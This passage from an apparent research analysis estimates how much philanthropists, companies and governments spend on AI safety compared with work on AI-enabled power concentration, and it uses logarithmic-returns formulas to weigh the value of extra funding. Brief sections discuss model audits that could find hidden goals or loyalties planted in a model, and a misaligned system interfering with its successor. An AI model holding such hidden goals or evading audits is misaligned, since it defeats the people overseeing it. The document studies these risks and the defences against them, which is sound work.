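Of the American initiatives described here, nine are mainly about safety: the three December bills, the shutdown bill, the Senate draft, the Sanders bill, Anthropic's draft, OpenAI's emails and the open letter. Only Anthropic's stand against the Pentagon is mainly about who may use AI for what. This tally is rough and the sample isn't random, since press coverage of AI bills tends to turn up bills about safety, and a search of surveillance or defence legislation would find more initiatives about who may use AI. But safety would still be well ahead if the tally were wrong by several entries.

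Staff numbers show the same pattern. McAleese estimated that the campaign group Pause AI alone had 20 full-time equivalent staff, more than the lower of the two published guesses at how many people work full-time on power concentration.

A comparison with industry spending is harder, because companies and safety groups don't always take opposite sides. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a senior OpenAI executive endorsed independent reviews of AI models. Advocacy groups praised the July version of the FRONTIER Act for similar reasons. The head of the non-profit Fathom welcomed it as a step towards a competitive market of independent verifiers, in endorsements collected by Capitol Releases. Sorting lobbying money by donor would count OpenAI's spending on that bill as industry opposition to safety rules, when at least part of it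 supported them.

The better method is to make one row for each pair of organisation and bill, and to take the organisation's position from a public statement. Spending should be given as a range unless the organisation supplies the share of staff time it spent on that bill. In an invented example, three groups spent $2 million, $600,000 and $400,000 on all their lobbying in a year, and only the third can show that it spent half its time on a bill limiting officials' use of AI. Confirmed spending on the bill is $200,000, but the total could be as high as $2.8 million, because the other two groups could have spent everything on it. The same rule would produce an equally wide range for safety bills, and the two ranges might well overlap even if safety campaigns were spending ten times as much.

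## Comparing the totals with spending on misalignment and misuse

Grants are a better basis than lobbying reports for comparing spending on different risks, because funders often publish how much they gave and to whom. In the simplest comparison, the $4 million that the Future of Life Institute announced for its programme on power concentration is about 0.7% of what philanthropists spent on AI safety in 2025. That percentage depends on what is included in both amounts, but far more on what is counted as funding for work on power concentration.

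### What philanthropists spend on AI safety

A mid-2026 digest of AI safety funders has the most complete figures, some taken from grant databases and others estimated from sources such as job advertisements and fundraising totals. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2025 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 | Public grants from two of its funds |
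| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 | A staff member's statement, covering money that Longview directed for other donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 | Recommendations from its 2025 round |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit | 30 | 100 | A forum page about the organisation |
| Schmidt Sciences, a science foundation | 10 | 20 | The size of an announced programme |
| AISTOF, a fund for urgent grants | 10 | No estimate | A third of the $30 million it raised over three years |
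| Manifund, an open grant platform | 6 | 6 | Grants made through the platform |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 3 | No estimate | A guess, since the fund hasn't reported payouts for some time |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | No safety grants yet |
| Lightcone Commons, a new grant round | 0 | 20 | Not yet running |
| BlueDot Impact, a training organisation | 0 | 4 | No grants yet |
| Total | 554 | 1,780 | |

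Two of the 2025 entries look too high. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives a lower figure of $351 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding that year. Policy grants, which the description doesn't mention, might explain the gap, and 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* also puts Coefficient's AI safety giving at over $400 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's $35 million is roughly its entire 2025 round, of which about $29.4 million went to AI. Using the lower figure for both funders reduces the total to about $499 million.

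Some money is also counted twice. For example, AISTOF makes grants through Manifund, and Longview mostly advises other donors, some of whom may be listed separately. But even if all the money Longview and Manifund moved were double counted, removing it would leave a total of $488 million. Double counting is a bigger problem in the count of dedicated grants, where one transfer to Longview exceeded the whole field's known funding.

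Other errors make the total too low. The digest includes only Coefficient's public grants, and nobody outside Coefficient knows how much the private ones add. Some funders are also missing from the table. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announces commitments to a non-profit that researches AI safety, and names five main supporters. Three of them are in the table, but the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the AI Safety Fund are not. Adding the whole $30 million would count the first three funders' money twice, while excluding it leaves out what the other two gave. The announcement doesn't divide the money by funder or by year, so FAR.AI would have to supply the breakdown.

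The Future of Life Institute isn't in the table either, so the 0.7% is a ratio between two separate sums rather than a share of one total. Adding the $4 million to the $554 million would barely change it.

The total for 2026 will be much larger. Coefficient committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than it says it committed in all of 2025. But some of the digest's forecasts are crude. Its figure for Longview, for example, is double the first half-year's growth in a running total on Longview's website.

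The longer-term forecasts don't belong in the comparison. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient's chief executive expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. That projection covers donations to all causes and depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing on the stock market.

### What companies and governments spend

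AI companies may spend more on safety than all philanthropists combined, but they don't publish the figure. A chart in R&D World puts Anthropic's research and development spending at $9.74 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $19.5 billion a year at that rate, without separating out safety. If about 2.8% of that went to safety, it would match the $554 million that philanthropists gave in 2025.

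Estimates based on staff numbers are much lower. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggests that the people at generative AI companies who focus on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. *Corporate Responses*, an online overview of the industry, estimates that Google DeepMind has 60 to 100 safety staff, costing $30–60 million, and Meta has 40 to 80, costing $20–40 million. Both estimates imply $500,000 to $600,000 a person, so the totals may be headcounts multiplied by a typical cost. The DeepMind headcount is also hard to reconcile with McAleese's tables, which give the company only 40 FTEs.

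If AI companies employ 300 safety staff at $500,000 each per year, they spend $150 million a year on them. This estimate excludes computing, which can cost more than the staff who use it, and engineers who make models more reliable because customers want reliable products. Deciding whether those engineers' work counts as safety is like deciding whether a union contract counts as work on power concentration.

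Research papers are another indication of companies' priorities, though a weak one. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* tries to measure the share of the companies' work that goes to safety, but acknowledges that the variable it measures has a dubious connection to that share. If a company published half its safety research and almost none of its work on making models more capable, its publications would greatly overstate the share of its budget that goes to safety.

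Staff numbers give a rough minimum for government spending. McAleese's tables list 75 FTEs at the UK AI Security Institute and 50 at the European AI Office. At Forethought's cost of about $317,000 per FTE, the two bodies would spend about $40 million a year, not counting any grants or computing.

80,000 Hours uses a round figure of $1 billion a year for spending on AI alignment and control. This includes government money as well as grants, but it is an order-of-magnitude estimate and deliberately high. The Future of Life Institute's $4 million is 0.4% of it. Adding the staff estimates for companies and governments to the philanthropic total gives $744 million and a ratio of 0.5%. Using any of these denominators changes the ratio by less than a factor of two, but including company spending on computing could change it more if that spending ran to billions of dollars.

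### Misalignment and misuse don't separate cleanly

The records are not enough to divide the $554 million between misalignment and misuse, though funders' stated aims help with a few programmes. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals*, issued for technical safety research before the organisation became Coefficient Giving, singles out the risk of misaligned AI systems. Grants under that call count as misalignment spending unless their descriptions show otherwise.

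Most funders have several aims. Macroscopic wants to prevent misuse but also supports research on the welfare of AI systems and on cooperation between them. The OpenAI Foundation's AI Resilience programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of models and AI's effects on young people. A grant to defend hospitals from hackers would address misuse and a grant to test whether models deceive their users would address misalignment, but the programme's total doesn't separate the two.

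Grant titles often don't show which risk the money addresses either. The grants that Open Philanthropy filed under risks from advanced AI include $1,610,178 for "general support" of an organisation called SeedAI, $500,000 for a leadership training programme at Speculative Technologies, and $37,000 for SecureBio to improve AI benchmarks. SecureBio works on biosecurity, so its grant is probably about misuse. The other two grants can't be matched to a risk this way. In this small and unrepresentative group, the title and recipient indicate the risk for less than 2% of the money.

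The share of the $554 million that went to misalignment makes little difference to the ratio. If the share was half, the $4 million would equal 1.4% of spending on misalignment. If it was 90%, the figure would be 0.8%. By contrast, the low and high totals for grants on power concentration differ by a factor of 24, so further work on the comparison should start with those grants.

Misuse complicates the comparison further, because much of the spending that protects against it has nothing to do with AI. Vaccines and disease monitoring would help against an engineered pandemic whether or not its maker had used a chatbot. Coefficient's biosecurity grants, which it counts separately from AI safety, rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and passed $150 million during 2026. The table uses figures from Coefficient and 80,000 Hours to show how much the comparison depends on which of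 this spending is counted.

| Spending against pandemics | Amount | $4 million as a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient's biosecurity grants, 2025 | $65 million | 6% |
| The efforts likely to help most in the worst cases | Probably under $100 million | Over 4% |
| All philanthropy | $1 billion | 0.4% |
| All spending on preventing and mitigating outbreaks, 2024 | $130 billion | 0.003% |

The rule for which spending counts has to be equally strict for both problems. Most of the $130 billion goes to ordinary disease control, just as most spending on courts goes to ordinary justice, so comparing it with dedicated grants on power concentration would be unfair. A strict count of spending on power concentration should be compared with the top two rows. Even then, biosecurity gets roughly 16 to 25 times as much money. No comparable figure exists for AI-enabled cyberattacks, since companies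 pay for most of their own defences.

### Spreading the $4 million over time

The 0.7% figure is based on counting the whole $4 million in one year, although the Future of Life Institute's awards can last up to three. Spread evenly over three years, the $4 million would be $1.3 million a year, or 0.24% of the $554 million that funders gave in 2025. Counting it all in one year is more consistent with that total, because many of Coefficient's grants also last several years and are counted in full in the year of the award.

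However, a programme that has run only once doesn't establish an annual rate. If no one makes further dedicated grants in 2026, that year's ratio will be zero. Longview's call makes that unlikely, but Longview hasn't published its awards. To keep pace with the expected growth in AI safety funding, dedicated grants in 2026 would have to reach about $13 million (0.72% of $1,780 million). That is less than 4% of what the digest expects Longview to direct this year, so a single funder could provide it.

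### How much credit an audit deserves

Counting part of the spending on dual-purpose work toward the power concentration total changes the ratio far more. Model audits are the best example of such work. Auditors can test a model in many situations, search its training data for anything that might have taught it a hidden goal, and use interpretability tools to examine its internals. These checks could reveal a goal that emerged by accident in training as well as one that an executive planted.

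The two threats differ in who controls the audit, though. A misaligned model can't normally dismiss its auditors, but a chief executive can, or can refuse them access to the version of the model that matters. 80,000 Hours raises the problem of limited access. It also notes that if one company is far ahead of the others, nobody outside may have AI good enough to find a loyalty the company has hidden. An audit that protects well against accidents may therefore protect poorly against the company's own leaders. An outside auditor with a legal right to inspect every model would deserve more credit than an internal team that reports to the chief executive.

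Internal security varies in the same way. A company can restrict who may copy a model or alter its training, and can log every change. These restrictions make it harder for a misaligned system to interfere with its successor if they cover AI agents working inside the company. Requiring a second person to approve changes by senior staff also makes it harder for them to plant a secret loyalty in a model. A firewall against foreign hackers does much less to stop insiders, who already have access.

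How much of this spending to count toward power concentration depends on the question. Counting none of it is right for someone who wants to know what funders have chosen to do about power concentration, since most audits would happen without that concern. Counting half suits someone dividing a budget between the two risks, because the two shares then add up to the amount spent. Counting all of it is appropriate for measuring how much protection society has, because catching misalignment doesn't make an audit less useful against people plotting to seize power, but the totals for the two risks will then add up to more than was spent.

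Let *d* be the share of AI safety money that goes to dual-purpose work, and *c* the credit it gets, from 0 to 1. The ratio is then

0.7% + *c* × *d*

No published record gives *d*. Dual-purpose work exceeds the Institute's entire programme if *d* is more than 0.7% and the work is counted in full, or if *d* is more than 1.4% and it is counted at half. Audits and internal security probably exceed both thresholds. The next table uses an invented figure for *d* of 10%, or $55.4 million. It also adds wider work, represented by Humanity AI, the coalition of American foundations.

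| What counts towards power concentration | Amount | Compared with $554 million |
|---|---|---|
| The two dedicated awards with known amounts | $0.24 million | 0.04% |
| All four dedicated awards, if the other two were of ordinary size | $0.44–1.2 million | 0.1–0.2% |
| The Institute's announced maximum | $4 million | 0.7% |
| All 13 awards, from the secondary database | $5.6 million | 1.0% |
| Announced maximum, plus half of dual-purpose work | $31.7 million | 5.7% |
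| Announced maximum, plus all dual-purpose work | $59.4 million | 10.7% |
| The same, plus Humanity AI's first wider grants | $65.4 million | 11.8% |
| The same, but with a fifth of Humanity AI's five-year pledge instead of those grants | $159.4 million | 28.8% |

The figure in the bottom row is more than 600 times the one in the top row. It is also the least defensible, because it counts the full value of a pledge that includes driverless cars and museum projects. Any figure from 0.1% to about 11% could be defended, depending on the question. Using the coding sheet's lower rate for dual-purpose grants, 20%, would give 2.7%.

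Anyone who publishes a ratio should state how much dual-purpose money they assume and what share of it they count toward power concentration. Otherwise, if one person reports 1% and another reports 10%, readers can't tell whether the two disagree about actual spending or only about how to count audits.

### What an extra dollar is worth

A low ratio matters mainly because of diminishing returns. The usual assumption is that returns are logarithmic, which means that each doubling of resources does the same amount of good. Going from $1 million to $2 million would then help as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. If *I* is a problem's importance, *T* its tractability and *R* the resources it already receives, the total benefit is

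benefit = *I* × *T* × ln(*R*)

The value of one more dollar is the slope of this curve:

value of an extra dollar = *I* × *T* / *R*

80,000 Hours uses the same reasoning to compare AI risk with global health. If the two were similar in scale and AI risk received 1% as much money, extra work on AI risk would do about 100 times as much good.

For power concentration, suppose that the problem is half as important as misalignment and a fifth as tractable. These are invented values, and they make *I* × *T* one-tenth of the figure for misalignment. With $4 million going to power concentration and, for simplicity, the full $554 million going to misalignment, an extra dollar for power concentration does

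0.1 × 554 / 4 ≈ 14

times as much good. Use $59.4 million instead of $4 million, to include all the dual-purpose work, and the result is 0.93, so the extra dollar would do slightly more good in misalignment. Nothing about the danger or the available remedies has changed between the two calculations.

Each percentage in the previous table is also a break-even point. An extra dollar does more good in power concentration than in misalignment if *I* × *T* for power concentration is more than that percentage (0.7% or 10.7%, for example) of its value for misalignment. A person who thinks the two problems are equally important can apply the same thresholds to tractability alone.

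The boundary also affects which kind of work looks best. A dollar spent on audits helps with misalignment and, to the extent that audits are credited as power concentration work, with power concentration too. The figures below use the same assumptions and show the value of each dollar as a multiple of the value of a dollar spent on ordinary misalignment work.

| Credit for dual-purpose work | Dollar for dedicated work | Dollar for an audit |
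|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 | 1.0 |
| Half | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Whole | 0.9 | 1.9 |

If audits get no credit for helping with power concentration, the extra money is better spent on dedicated work, but if they get full credit, audits are about twice as good as either alternative. So if a funder decides that power concentration is less neglected than it seemed because audits already help with it, that is a reason to fund more audits.

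The formula gives only the value of the next dollar, which falls quickly in a small field. A $10 million grant would multiply a $4 million budget by 3.5 but increase a $554 million budget by less than 2%. With the invented values and no credit for dual-purpose work, the whole grant does 7 times as much good in power concentration as in the larger field, half the advantage of the first dollar. The formula also makes the first dollar spent on an untouched problem almost infinitely valuable, although a new field may need a minimum outlay before it produces anything, such as two years' salary for a few people to work out which questions to ask.

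Anyone who includes wider work in the total resources should also count the benefits of preventing ordinary monopoly and surveillance, since that is what most of the money is for. Comparing the broad field's budget with the importance of the narrow problem alone makes work on that problem look like worse value than it is.

The formula also fits poorly with 80,000 Hours' published ranking, which puts AI-enabled power concentration nearly level with loss of control of AI after taking neglectedness into account. By its figures, tens of people work on power concentration and about 1,000 on loss of control. If the formula held exactly, a near tie would mean that power concentration's importance multiplied by its tractability was about 1% to 10% of the figure for loss of control. 80,000 Hours doesn't endorse that estimate. It warns against taking very large differences between problems at face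 value, partly because resources spill over between problems and because the biggest and most neglected problems tend to be harder to solve.

### Whether a low share means too little money

If an AI-enabled seizure of power would be about as bad as losing control of AI, and has some chance of being prevented, then a field with 1% of the resources should have cheap opportunities that the larger field used up years ago. This argument for underinvestment doesn't need precise estimates. With the narrow boundary, extra money would do more good for power concentration than for misalignment even if power concentration were 50 times less tractable.

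Power concentration might be less tractable than that. The forces behind it could be too strong for a few research groups to affect, especially if one company gains a huge lead over the rest. As 80,000 Hours notes, people in authority might also remove safeguards that become inconvenient, which makes this problem unlike most technical ones, where people rarely oppose a fix.

A counterargument is that almost everybody would lose from extreme concentration, including most people who are powerful now, so a defence could find allies in rival companies and governments. Also, if nobody knows whether the problem is tractable, spending a few million dollars on testing defences could show whether a much larger budget is justified or the money should go elsewhere. This second argument supports a short round of exploratory grants better than a permanent budget as large as the one for misalignment.

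A more serious objection is that extra work could backfire and do more harm than good. 80,000 Hours warns that if everyone believes their rivals are trying to consolidate power, some may try to seize it first. Publicity could also provoke opposition from those who stand to gain from concentration. Neglect doesn't justify harmful work, and in the formula it makes the harm larger, because a negative tractability divided by a small budget gives a large loss. The first clumsy project in a field could therefore do more damage than the hundredth.

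80,000 Hours recommends focusing on work against AI power concentration that is hard to misuse, such as transparency measures and audits. Much of that work also serves other purposes, so if the field followed this advice, the total for work dedicated to power concentration might stay small even as useful work grew.

A shortage of grantmakers may be a less worrying explanation for the low share. Hazell (2026) estimates in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that only 30 to 60 people in the world make AI safety grants. A manager at Coefficient, quoted by 80,000 Hours, says that a new AI grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that without the hire the money would usually stay in an account for another year. Coefficient is 80,000 Hours' main funder and wants to recruit, so it has an interest in stressing the shortage. The claim is still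 plausible, because the field's budget may triple in a year.

A shortage of grantmakers could especially hurt small fields. Coefficient's 226 public grants in 2025 averaged about $1.8 million, while the Future of Life Institute's 13 awards averaged $310,000 to $430,000, depending on which total is right. If every grant takes about the same time to assess, a busy grantmaker can direct four to six times as much money by choosing grants of Coefficient's average size. The low share would then reflect how grantmakers use their time, not necessarily a judgment that power concentration is less important.

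That suggests adding a grantmaker who works only on power concentration, rather than adding money to the existing pool. If that person granted $30 million in a year, the total would be at least five times the Institute's whole programme. Good projects might run out before then, since a dozen full-time workers can't absorb $30 million. Career grants like those Longview offered are a sensible start, because they pay people to enter the field before anyone expects them to build large organisations.

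Hidden funding could also make the share look too low, but the headcounts limit how large that error could be. To reach 5% of the 2025 total, dedicated work would need $27.7 million a year. At Forethought's cost per FTE, that would employ 87 people full time, several times the published guess of perhaps a dozen. Three times that guess, or 36 full-time workers, would cost $11.4 million, which is 2.1% of the total. Hidden funding could therefore explain a threefold error in the ratio, but a much larger error would require the headcounts to be badly wrong too. The staff share is a rough estimate, but at about 0.9% it gives no sign of a large hidden field.

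None of these objections defeats the case for spending more, at least while dedicated grants total a few million dollars. Low tractability and fear of backfire affect which projects to fund, and scarce talent affects how fast to grow. The choice of which work to count is a more serious challenge. Someone who counts all spending on audits and internal security could reasonably conclude that society already spends a fair amount on this problem, and that what is lacking is work that audits can't replace, such as rules on who may command an automated army.

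People can also respond to a neglected problem without spending money on it. 80,000 Hours advises most people to bear the risk in mind and leave direct work to those who are well placed for it. This advice applies especially to people at AI companies and in AI policy, whose decisions can concentrate power by accident. For example, an engineer designing a model's access controls might add a rule that no executive can change the model's instructions alone. That could take an afternoon and would not appear in a grant database or a headcount. If many people followed the advice, the risk could fall while the ratio stayed below 1%.
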